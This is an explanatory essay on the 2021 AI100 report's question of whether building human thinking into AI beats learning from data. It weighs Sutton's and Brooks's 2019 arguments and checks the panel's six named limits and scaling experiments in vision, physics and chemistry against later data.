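# The 2021 AI100 report on building in how people think versus learning from data

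## The question and the panel's answer in 2021

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University programme that recruits a new panel of experts every five years to assess the state of AI. Its second panel reported in September 2021, answering twelve "standing questions" that the organisers wanted later panels to answer again. The last, Standing Question 12, was whether "building in how we think" works as an engineering strategy in the long run. The panel replied, with several hedges, that AI would probably need both hand-written methods and methods that learn from data, and that the dominance of deep learning might be near its end.

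As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Eric Horvitz convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009. According to AI100, that panel's questions were too large for a single study, so Horvitz proposed a century of studies, and Stanford accepted in 2014. The first report (2016) focused on North American cities. For the second, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the Standing Committee that oversees the programme wrote questions that later reports could ask again. Horvitz explained in the preface that it takes at least two points to define a line. Seventeen people wrote the report under Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University. They came from law, sociology, economics and political science as well as AI, and the pandemic kept them from meeting in person.

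In this dispute, a general method is one that uses little knowledge of any particular problem and improves with more computation. Search and learning are the main examples. Built-in structure is anything designers fix in advance rather than leave the system to learn, such as a rule, the layout of a network or a separate module for reasoning. Deep learning is the training of neural networks, which are layered programs whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts these values little by little using examples. Scaling means improving such a system by giving it more parameters, data or computation.

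### Sutton's argument

The phrase in the question comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short blog post published on 13 March 2019 by Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward). Sutton (2019) claimed that the main lesson of seventy years of AI research was that general methods that exploit growing computation are ultimately the most effective, by a wide margin.

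His argument starts with the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. This is a broader form of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that processing power doubles about every two years. Researchers nonetheless tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed, and on that assumption human knowledge is one of the few things left that can improve a program. Adding it helps at once and pleases the researchers. The gains later flatten because the added knowledge has complicated the program and made it worse at using the extra computation that becomes available shortly after a typical project ends. Then a rival approach that uses less human knowledge and more search or learning overtakes the field.

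Sutton's argument depends mostly on the claim that built-in knowledge gets in the way later. He allowed that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", but thought that in practice they do, because time spent on one is not spent on the other and people grow attached to the approach they have invested in. This is a generalisation about how researchers behave, and it would not apply to a team whose built-in structure made better use of each new generation of hardware.

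Four cases support the generalisation. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they objected that people did not play chess by brute force. Computer Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. Researchers first put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game, and Sutton judged that effort "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale. Go programs also played against themselves to learn a value function, an estimate of how good a position is, whereas learning had played little part in the 1997 chess program.

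In a speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as produced by a hidden sequence of states and estimate that sequence statistically. The statistical entrants won, and over the following decades statistical methods took over most of language processing. Deep learning then reduced the role of human knowledge further and used even more computation. Early computer vision programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or hand-designed local features known as SIFT, but deep networks replaced all of these methods.

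Sutton chose these four cases as the most prominent and did not compare them with cases where a general method failed. He also did not mention that examples are plentiful in all four, which favours his argument. A game program can generate unlimited practice games, and recordings and photographs are abundant, so the cases do not show what happens when examples are scarce.

He did leave some structure for designers to build in. Modern vision networks, he wrote, use only "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. If *T* shifts an image *x* and *f* is the convolution, then *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *T*(*f*(*x*)), apart from effects at the borders. In other words, when the image shifts, the response shifts with it and is otherwise unchanged. Convolution also needs far fewer adjustable weights. A three-by-three-pixel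 detector uses the same nine at every position, whereas a layer connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to every point of an equally large output would have 100 million.

This is hard to reconcile with the end of the essay, where Sutton lists space and symmetries among the things designers should stop building in. Convolution builds in a symmetry of space. He may have meant only to describe how little the winning systems of 2019 still had built in, and expected even that to go, or he may have thought so small an amount harmless. He recommended "meta-methods", procedures that can find and capture the complexity of the world for themselves, rather than a store of what people have already found.

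### Brooks's reply

Rodney Brooks, one of the founders of behaviour-based robotics, replied six days later with *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), which first discusses convolution. People designed the front end of convolutional networks to handle objects appearing anywhere in the frame, and making the networks learn this too would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

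Brooks's main criticism was that human work had moved to a different part of the process. His example was a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which a network trained for autonomous driving mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks wrote that no person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and can see the red in almost any light, an ability vision researchers call colour constancy. Tens of millions of training images had not been enough to give the network this ability. People could build bigger training sets and encode the lesson in the labels, but they would then still be supplying the knowledge themselves. He called this "sleight of hand", and said the same of designing network layouts and training regimes, which people still had to do by hand for most problems.

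The rest of the reply was about the resources that learning requires. Training sets could contain billions of examples where a person may need only a handful, and only very large companies could afford the computation. Moore's law was slowing. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Chips specialised for running trained networks would help, but they tie the hardware to one kind of network and require more human design. His own lesson was that researchers should count all the resources a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

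Sutton's concessions answer some of these objections. He accepted convolution, and people have to invent meta-methods too, so human ingenuity in a learning system doesn't by itself contradict his view. He objected to using that ingenuity to write down what people know about chess or speech. His essay doesn't answer the point about labels, since it mentions "huge training sets" for speech but not the people who prepared them. His concessions also don't answer the argument from cost, which challenges his premise that computation will keep getting cheaper. If it doesn't, waiting for more of it stops being a good plan.

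Brooks and Sutton actually disagree over cases like colour constancy. Brooks would consider building in a stage for it, while Sutton's argument implies that such a stage would help for a few years and then hold the system back. The first reader to comment under Brooks's post thought both were right and proposed a test that neither had stated. Built-in knowledge should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, though the commenter added that it is not at all obvious how to do this.

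### The panel's reasoning

Littman discussed both posts with Dave Ackley on their podcast in April 2019, before he chaired the panel (AIhub's *Computing up*, 2019). In the panel's answer, AI100's *SQ12. Does it appear “building in how we think” works*, Sutton and Brooks represent the two sides of psychology's old debate over nature and nurture. "Nature" here means a solution that people engineer in advance, and "nurture" means one that a machine learns from data.

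The panel then described the field's history as a pendulum swinging between general and specialised methods. In the 1960s and 1970s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell tried to build general-purpose methods. In the 1980s expert systems, programs full of hand-coded specialist knowledge, easily surpassed them. In the 2010s large data sets and faster processors let deep learning outperform specialised, hand-tuned methods. In the 2020s, the panel wrote, the general methods were "running into limits", and it named six: computation, model size, sustainability, data, brittleness and a lack of semantics. These limits were starting to push researchers back towards designing specialised components.

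The analogy and the pendulum do not quite match, because the distinction between general and specialised methods is different from the one between learned and engineered methods. The panel joined the two with the word "roughly". Simon and Newell's methods were general, but people wrote them without drawing on large data sets. The chess program of 1997 won by search, a general method, with hardly any learning. It is hard to say whether either belongs to nature or to nurture in the panel's scheme. The return of general methods in the 2010s was therefore more a move to something new than a return to Simon and Newell's approach.

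Past swings between the two approaches don't mean there will be another. By the panel's own account, deep learning succeeded when data and fast processors became available, and it would lose ground if they ran short or stopped helping. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the six limits rather than on the history.

AI100's panel concluded that the answer was "perhaps likely" to lie somewhere in between, and called either extreme a straw man. Even at "peak nurture", it noted, designers chose architectures to suit the task, using convolutional networks for vision and, for language, the transformer, which learns which parts of its input to relate to one another. (Transformers have since overtaken convolutional networks in much of vision, which weakens the example.) The label "straw man" is fair, but neither Sutton nor Brooks held an extreme view. Sutton had kept convolution and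 meta-methods, and Brooks never proposed to do without learning. Rejecting the extremes therefore did not resolve their actual disagreement.

The panel expected that researchers would likely need both general methods and special-purpose, hand-coded ones, along with faster processors and more data. Three of its other statements about the future say more about which methods would lead:

- The recent dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end". The panel gave no date and no measure of dominance.
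- Combining machine learning with more traditional reasoning is "likely to continue to be a winning recipe". This stands in the caption to a picture of a crossword that the hybrid program Dr. Fill had partly solved, and it too has no date.
- Neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules, "may be" where the field makes most progress over the next decade, that is, until about 2031. Progress here means progress towards "the AI dream", which the panel had just described as replicating intelligent behaviour in machines.

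Of these three forecasts, only the one about neurosymbolic AI has a deadline, and only the one about combined methods uses the word "likely". A forecast that something "may" happen is consistent with almost any outcome. But a reader in 2021 would have taken the three together as advice about where to look, so it is fair to ask whether the advice was good. The short summary at the front of the report is blunter than the full answer. The panel kept the sentence about deep learning and the need for both kinds of method, but left out the straw man, the crossword and neurosymbolic AI.

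The third panel, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, reported on 10 November 2026. It credited scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but said that scaling was now running into limits of data and compute, according to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The 2021 panel, which also included Toby Walsh, had likewise found general methods close to their limits, before scaling produced those advances. The new panel expects the remedies to be smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. More time to reason means more computation spent on each answer, which is closer to Sutton's approach than to hand-coded components.

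### What "building in" can mean

Sutton warned against building in "how we think we think", meaning researchers' theories of their own minds, which may be wrong. The speech and game researchers in his examples failed because they built systems to work the way they believed their own minds worked. The Standing Committee's question has only one "we think", and the panel did not restore the other. The question is therefore about how people actually think, and a "yes" would not contradict Sutton.

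Sutton also made a broader argument that the contents of minds are so complex that even a correct account of them would never be finished, so designers should not try to write one down. Yet he wanted agents "that can discover like we can". This means copying the process by which people think, which makes him a qualified supporter of building in how we think.

At least four different practices go under the name.

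| What designers build in | Example | Positions in 2019 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of a domain | Phonemes in speech recognition | Sutton against; Brooks open to it where it saves cost | Systems without the rules catch up as computation grows |
| Network design | Convolution | Sutton accepts a little; Brooks counts it as human knowledge | A plainer design does as well, given enough data |
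| Imitation of human cognition | A reasoning module based on a psychological theory | Sutton against; Brooks takes human vision as a guide | Systems designed without regard to human thought do better |
| External tools | A proof checker, which verifies each step of a formal proof | Neither discusses them | The system does as well without the tool |

The rows overlap. Colour constancy is both a fact about light and surfaces and a feature of human sight, so it could go in two of them. External tools are the furthest from the question as the committee worded it. A proof checker such as Lean is entirely hand-written, but it does not imitate a mathematician, since most mathematicians do not think in steps that small. Similarly, a Go program that learns by playing itself still needs rules that determine which moves are legal and who has won, but few people would call those rules a theory of how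 Go players think.

When the four are lumped together, "somewhere in between" is very hard to refute. Every learning system has some architecture that a person chose, so none is purely "nurture", and none is purely "nature" because it learns. On this reading, GPT-3, the large language model that the panel used to illustrate the limits of scaling, is in between, and so is a 1980s rule system with one learned component. The panel's answer would have been just as true if deep learning had taken over every field after 2021 or if expert systems had returned.

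Each of the four can fail independently of the others. If a language model proves more theorems when it can use Lean, that is evidence for external tools, but it doesn't show whether vision networks need convolution. If a plain transformer matches a convolutional network after training on enough images, that is evidence against one piece of network design, not against proof checkers. The panel's forecast about neurosymbolic AI depends mostly on reasoning modules and tools, but its evidence from "peak nurture" was about network design.

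## Trends: the six limits the panel named, measured since 2021

The AI100 panel said researchers were returning to specialised components because of the six limits. A limit supports that claim only if it held general methods back and hand-designed components offered a way round it. Most of the six were real in some form, but developers kept the general methods and mostly dealt with the limits by spending more, choosing better data or training for longer.

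### Moore's law

The panel attributed the end of Moore's law to quantum limits and development costs. A footnote put the official end at 2014, when the industry body that planned chip development dropped the doubling as a goal.

AI chips have still improved at close to the pace of Moore's law. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from the institute that also administers AI100, shows that their peak performance grew exponentially from 2008 to 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reported in its machine learning hardware database (2024) that performance on 16-bit numbers rose by about 43% a year, performance per watt by about 40% and performance per dollar by about 30%. Speed and efficiency therefore roughly matched Moore's law, which would require a doubling every two years, or 41% a year. The cost of a computation fell more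 slowly, halving roughly every two years and eight months.

The hardware in use gained less efficiency than the best new chips. According to Stanford HAI, the world's installed AI computing capacity grew about 10.9-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the power it needs grew about 8.3-fold. Computation per watt therefore rose only about 31% in two years. The estimate is rough because the count included more manufacturers from 2024.

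Designers achieved much of the gain by adding circuits that only multiply matrices, the main operation in a neural network, and by storing numbers in fewer bits, rather than by shrinking transistors. Halving the bits roughly doubles the operations a chip can perform each second. Designers have already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, so they can't halve them many more times.

The panel correctly expected specialised hardware, and named Google's Tensor Processing Units as an example. These chips are specialised for the arithmetic that all neural networks share and contain no knowledge of speech, chess or any other subject, so they make general methods cheaper. Brooks could still count them as human ingenuity, but they gave researchers no reason to go back to hand-coded solutions.

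### Model size

The AI100 panel noted that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was more than ten times the size of the largest language model three months earlier. It cited an OpenAI calculation that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. The panel concluded that even if Moore's law continued, "such an accelerated rate of growth in model size is unsupportable".

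A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. With *d* = 3.5, it grows about 11-fold in a year and about 145,000-fold in five years. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, making it one of the largest training runs with a public estimate. The table compares growth over the 62 months between the two models.

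| | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth, May 2020 to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute at the rate the panel cited | 3.5 months | 11-fold | 215,000-fold |
| Training compute from GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 5.8 months | 4.2-fold | 1,600-fold |
| Moore's law | 24 months | 1.4-fold | 6-fold |
| Computation per dollar on AI chips | 32 months | 1.3-fold | 4-fold |

The second row agrees with a wider survey by Sevilla and Roldán (2024), *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*. The panel was right that the old rate could not last. If it had, a mid-2025 model would have needed about 135 times as much computation as Grok 4.

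The report was wrong about the consequence. Cheaper chips alone could not supply 1,600-fold growth in five years, so companies bought many more chips, ran them for longer and kept them busier. Stanford HAI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. That figure covers all installed chips, including those that serve users, so it doesn't measure training runs directly, but it shows that higher spending made up for most of the growth that Moore's law no longer provided.

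The panel also moved from training compute to parameter count as if the two had to grow together. For an ordinary language model, the number of training operations is about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (word-sized pieces of text) processed in training. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion gives the 3.1 × 10²³ above. Developers can therefore increase compute by training a model of the same size on more text. A 145,000-fold increase in compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, would increase each about 380-fold.

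Developers did shift towards training on more text. Stanford HAI lists Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters, 17 times as many as GPT-3, and reports that leading models now train on tens of trillions of tokens. Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but actual counts have probably grown more, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish theirs. The formula also omits some features of newer systems, such as networks that use only part of their parameters for each token. Still, parameter count stopped being a good measure of scale soon after the panel relied on it.

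In some sciences, small models with more built-in structure have outperformed large ones. Stanford HAI reports that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one nearly 200 times larger, and that MSAPairformer, with 111 million, beat the previous leaders on a protein benchmark. Both take aligned sequences from related organisms or proteins as input, which builds in the knowledge that evolution preserves the parts of a sequence that matter. These results fit the panel's view better than any from general language models.

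### Sustainability

The panel listed sustainability as a limit but gave several reasons to think it was a mild one. Companies were making data centres more efficient faster than they were expanding them, and their carbon footprint had been stable for five years. GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars to build, but offsetting the emissions from its training would cost only a few thousand.

Patterson, Gonzalez, Le and colleagues estimated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. Stanford HAI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons, about 132 times as much. Training compute rose about 1,600-fold between the two models, so emissions per operation fell roughly 12-fold. The two estimates use different methods, so the comparison is approximate, but efficiency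 clearly improved a great deal, and emissions still rose because compute grew faster.

Offsets are still cheap compared with the hardware. At an assumed 10 dollars a ton, offsetting GPT-3's emissions would cost about 5,500 dollars and Grok 4's about 730,000. But low offset prices were always a weak reason to dismiss the emissions, because the price of a carbon credit reflects supply and demand for credits, and a low price can mean that the credit represents little real reduction.

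The footprint has not stayed stable. Google's *Environmental Report* (2025) put the emissions covered by its climate target at 11.5 million tons in 2024, 51% above 2019, and attributed most of the rise to its supply chain. The panel had cited Microsoft's carbon neutrality since 2012 as a reassuring sign, but Microsoft's *Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) gave a 23.4% increase in emissions since 2020.

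Cleaner power and better efficiency continued to limit emissions. In 2024 Google's data centres used 27% more electricity, while the emissions from their energy fell by 12%. Microsoft's energy use had grown by 168% since 2020, much faster than its emissions. These improvements slowed the rise in total emissions but did not stop it, partly because constructing buildings and making chips also produces emissions.

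The panel also repeated a 2015 warning that computing and communications could consume half the world's electricity by 2030. This now looks far too high. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and projected just under 3% for 2030. Stanford HAI estimates that AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to New York state's peak demand. Running continuously at that capacity, they would use about 260 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of world generation. The same series gives 0.15 gigawatts for early 2022, but it is a running total of chips sold, based on data that begin that year, so the nearly 200-fold rise probably exaggerates the growth.

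Models also use resources after training. Stanford HAI estimates that answering users' requests with OpenAI's GPT-4o alone may take more water in a year than 1.2 million people need to drink.

Local opposition may constrain developers sooner than the global totals do. Constantin reported that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Hand-coded components would help only if they let developers do the same work with much less computation.

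### Data

The AI100 panel was concerned about problems with few examples. It wrote that deep learning often needs tens of thousands of examples or more, while a model to predict the success of heart-lung transplants would have only a few hundred. That number was too low even then, since the international transplant registry had recorded more than 3,000 of these operations in adults. The current worry is a shortage of new text, because developers of language models have already used much of the good text that people have written.

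Stanford HAI cites an Epoch AI projection that the supply of human text could run out between 2026 and 2032, and reports that leading researchers believe the best of it is already exhausted. AI-generated text has not been a full replacement, because models can deteriorate when it replaces human text in the first and longest phase of training. Mixing the two avoids this and can speed up training five- to tenfold, but the final model is no better than one trained on human text alone. AI-generated examples are more useful in the later phases, when developers train a model to follow instructions or to reason.

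Developers have also bought text, as Amazon did when it licensed articles from the *New York Times* in May 2025, and have chosen it more carefully. Stanford HAI's main example of careful selection is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Its makers removed duplicates, filtered for quality and changed the mixture of texts between stages of training. The index calls the results of a 32-billion-parameter version comparable to Grok 4's on several tests, including a school mathematics competition. That description is generous, since Olmo 3 scored 78.1% on the competition and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, according to the accompanying chart. But Olmo 3 has about a hundredth of the parameters, and its makers achieved these results largely through human judgement about data, which is consistent with Brooks's 2019 argument that human knowledge was moving into the training set.

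The transplant example is a better test of the panel's claim, and a general method has since made progress on problems of that size. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller, Purucker and colleagues (2025) described TabPFN, a transformer for tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They trained it once, on about 100 million artificial tables. A program generated each table by constructing a network of causes and effects, producing data from it and hiding one column for TabPFN to predict.

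A hospital with a new table does no further training. It gives TabPFN the patients whose outcomes are known together with those whose outcomes it wants to predict, and the network returns its predictions in one pass. If *D* is the set of known cases, *x* a new patient, *y* the outcome and *h* a process that might have produced the table, TabPFN approximates

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *h*) *p*(*h* | *D*) d*h*.

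TabPFN averages the predictions of all the processes the generator could have produced, giving more weight to those that fit the known cases. When there are few cases, many processes remain plausible, so the prediction is less confident. On classification problems, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

That is strong evidence that learning can be useful even when examples are scarce, but weaker evidence against building things in. People wrote the generator, and they built assumptions into TabPFN by choosing the generator's causal networks and making simple ones more common. They included nothing specific to transplants, however, and TabPFN can be used unchanged on credit records or soil samples. A real transplant model would also have to handle patients who are still alive when the study ends, which ordinary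 classification and regression don't do directly.

### Brittleness

According to the panel, changing a single pixel could make a recognition system classify a bus as a banana, and systems remained brittle despite years of research. Attacks of this kind still work. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer, Parasyris and colleagues, 2024) examined them using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Ordinary networks classify nearly all of the unaltered pictures correctly, but when an attacker could alter every pixel very slightly, the best network in the study classified only 74% correctly.

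The study also found that accuracy under attack improved slowly with larger networks and more data, and the fitted trend levelled off near 90%. People shown the altered pictures also seemed to reach only about 90%, because some alterations had turned the picture into something else. Scaling could therefore close most of the gap in principle, but the study described the scale required as impractical. This limit is among those that have changed least since 2021.

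The panel also used "brittle" for failures in new contexts, where the evidence is more mixed. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the best model in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 2* (2026) read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Stanford HAI also reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of the tasks in one simulated benchmark but only 12% of household tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure how much worse robots perform outside the simulator.

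A model that misreads clocks may never have learned the skill, rather than being brittle in the panel's first sense, and more pictures of clocks might be enough to fix it. But that fix would reveal little about the model's other weaknesses, and a user can't infer from its best results where it will fail. AI still makes mistakes that people would not, as the panel observed. The panel's inference that researchers would need specialised components to prevent such mistakes is much less certain, because the same general models improved from 12% to about 66% on a test of ordinary computer tasks, according to Stanford HAI.

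### Meaning

The last limit was semantic. The panel wrote that Google Translate would translate "the keyboard is dead" and "the keyboard is alive" word by word, without wondering why the metaphor works in the first and not in the second. This is an odd test, since a translator can translate both sentences correctly without considering that question. But the question is clear enough, and researchers have since asked language models similar questions.

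*Does GPT-3 Grasp Metaphors?* (Wachowiak and Gromann, 2023) tested whether GPT-3 could name the domain a metaphor borrows from. Calling a keyboard "dead", for example, borrows from the domain of living things. Given twelve worked examples, GPT-3 named the right domain for 65% of English sentences and 35% of Spanish ones. It often invented a domain that nothing in the sentence suggested.

Its successor GPT-4 did much better on a harder task. Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2024) translated metaphors from Serbian poetry into English, so that the metaphors were unlikely to be in the model's training data. *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* reports that judges who did not know an AI was involved preferred GPT-4's interpretations to those of college students.

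Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) were more sceptical in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*. They tested models on several sets of questions about what a metaphorical sentence implies. Sentence length and the number of words shared between a sentence and its possible meanings affected the scores more than the presence of a metaphor did. They attribute the models' apparent ability to understand metaphor to such surface features, general knowledge of language and the examples in the prompt.

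The two results are compatible, because a model can write a good reading of a poem and still rely on shared words in a multiple-choice test, as students sometimes do. As a claim about what systems can do, the panel's example is mostly out of date, since general language models explain unfamiliar metaphors without any hand-built theory of meaning. The panel also claimed that AI "understands" in a different way from people, and good answers alone can't show whether that is true.

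### The third panel's account

Smith reports that the 2026 panel responded to twelve standing questions and compared developments since 2021 with the earlier panel's assessments. None of its twelve published takeaways directly addresses whether it works to build in how people think. The closest is the first, on scaling and its limits, where the panel writes that the constraints are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute" (quoted in Winter (2026), *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*). Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on an answer.

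This resembles the 2021 diagnosis, but the details differ. In 2021 the shortage of data affected fields with few cases, whereas the new panel is concerned that high-quality data for the largest models is running out. It also says that investment in AI is straining energy, which was already a concern in 2021, and fresh water, which is a new one. Its takeaways omit Moore's law, brittleness, meaning, and neurosymbolic AI, which the 2021 panel had suggested might lead the decade.

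The earlier panel announced its limits early in a period of about five years in which training compute grew 1,600-fold, and that is a reason for caution about the new announcement. The case for a limit on compute is still stronger now, because it rests on cost. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or about 80-fold over five years at that rate. Companies could afford that growth when a run cost a few million dollars. The 2026 panel considers computation for frontier models already too expensive and writes that AI "is not yet paying its way", according to Constantin. It also warns that its report will be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

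## Controlled experiments: built-in structure against learning as scale grows

History is a poor test of Sutton's claim because too much changed at once. As speech researchers gave up phonetic rules, they also gained faster computers, more recordings and better training methods, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from giving up the rules. An experiment can hold data and computation fixed and vary only the built-in structure. Repeating it at several scales shows whether the structure's advantage grows, holds steady or disappears, which matters most for a claim about the long run.

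### What a crossover looks like

Researchers summarise such experiments with scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or computation. A simple one for data is

error = *E* + *B*/*D*^*b*

where *D* is the number of training examples, *E* is the error that no amount of data removes, and *B* and *b* are fitted constants. Helpful structure lowers *B*, because the model has less to learn. Wrong structure raises *E*, because the model cannot represent the right answer however many examples it sees. A rule that is nearly right can do both, and then it helps at first and hurts later, as Sutton said built-in knowledge does.

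The numbers in this table are invented to show such a case.

| Training examples | Built-in model: 0.30 + 2/*D*^0.3 | Learned model: 0.20 + 6/*D*^0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 220,000 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 million | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The curves cross where 4/*D*^0.3 equals 0.10, the difference between the two values of *E*. That makes *D*^0.3 equal to 40 and *D* about 220,000.

If the built-in structure is correct, it does not raise *E*, and the error curves need not cross. With *E* at 0.20 for both models, the learned model's error is higher than the structured model's by 4/*D*^0.3, which is positive for every *D*. The gap shrinks from 0.25 at 10,000 examples to 0.03 at 10 million, so a shrinking gap does not mean the curves will cross. The learned model always needs about 39 times as much data as the structured model to reach the same error.

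Built-in structure can also change the exponent *b*. If it raises *b*, the built-in model's relative advantage grows with scale, but if it lowers *b*, the learned model eventually does better even when *E* is equal. The same formula works with computation in place of data, but then a structure that is slow to run loses some of its advantage.

### Vision

The best-known case of learning overtaking built-in structure as scale grew came in vision. Dosovitskiy, Beyer, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture into small square patches and gave them to a nearly standard transformer as if they were words. The transformer had to learn which patches were neighbours, whereas a convolutional network has this built in. Trained on the 1.3 million pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection, the transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks.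 Trained on about 300 million pictures from a private Google collection, the largest transformer scored 88.6% on ImageNet, against 87.5% for a leading convolutional network, using about a quarter of the computation.

A later result makes it doubtful that this is a case like the invented example, with convolution helping when pictures are scarce and getting in the way when they are plentiful. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained newer convolutional networks on about 4 billion pictures, with computing budgets similar to those of large vision transformers. The best reached 90.4% on ImageNet, about the same as the transformers. The earlier transformer had therefore beaten one convolutional design and its training recipe, and convolution itself had not imposed a higher minimum error, at least at that scale. Outsiders cannot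 fully repeat either comparison, because the largest picture collections are private.

The 2020 transformer result was already almost a year old when AI100 cited convolutional networks for vision as "the right architecture for the right job". Together, the two studies suggest that the choice of architecture matters much less with billions of pictures than with a million. The panel's advice was sound for a project with few pictures, although such a project can now start from a network that someone else has trained on a huge collection. The studies give little support to the forecast that specialised designs would regain ground as general methods reached their limits.

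### Physics

Physics allows a cleaner test because the correct structure is known. Rotating a whole scene rotates the forces in it and changes nothing else. Researchers have designed networks whose output rotates when the input does, just as a convolution's output shifts when the image does. Networks with this kind of property are called equivariant.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared a standard transformer with one equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. Each network received the positions of 3 to 10 solid objects at two moments as they fell and collided, and predicted their positions at the next moment. A simulator supplied 400,000 scenes of 96 steps each, so data were practically unlimited. At every level of compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant transformer's error was about half the standard one's.

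Both errors fell at about the same rate as computation grew. The best fit put *E* at zero for both networks, which is plausible for a simulation that follows exact rules. When the built-in structure is correct, as it is here, the standard transformer may never overtake the network that has it. At the fitted rate, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error and catch up.

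Much of that advantage could disappear in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, but two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. The equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently because it performed many small operations.

Their fits also reveal little about much larger models. For *C* operations, the fitted error was 1.03/*C*^0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.14/*C*^0.236 for the equivariant one. Extrapolated, these curves cross near 10²⁷ operations, about twice the training compute of Grok 4 and 100 million times the study's largest budget. But the uncertainty in each exponent is larger than the difference between the two exponents, so the crossover could also come much earlier or not at all.

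The equivariant network's lead widened with fewer training scenes. The researchers then trained the standard transformer on randomly rotated and shifted copies of its examples, a technique called data augmentation. After thousands of passes through a small data set, it did as well as the equivariant network. Someone still has to know the symmetry to make the copies, so augmentation moves that knowledge from the network into the training data, as Brooks had said researchers were doing.

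A stronger result in favour of built-in structure comes from chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of message-passing network to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, using up to 34 million examples. These networks update their representation of each atom using information from neighbouring atoms.

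| Network | Treatment of rotation | Exponent for compute | Error removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Nothing built in | 0.14 | 28% |
| MC-EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric features that rotate with the molecule | 0.40 | 60% |

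Here structure changed the exponent, so its advantage grew with scale. Sutton had listed symmetries among the things to stop building in, but within the range of this experiment, following that advice would have hurt performance more with each increase in computation. The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured hours on identical processors, so the objection about slow operations does not hold here.

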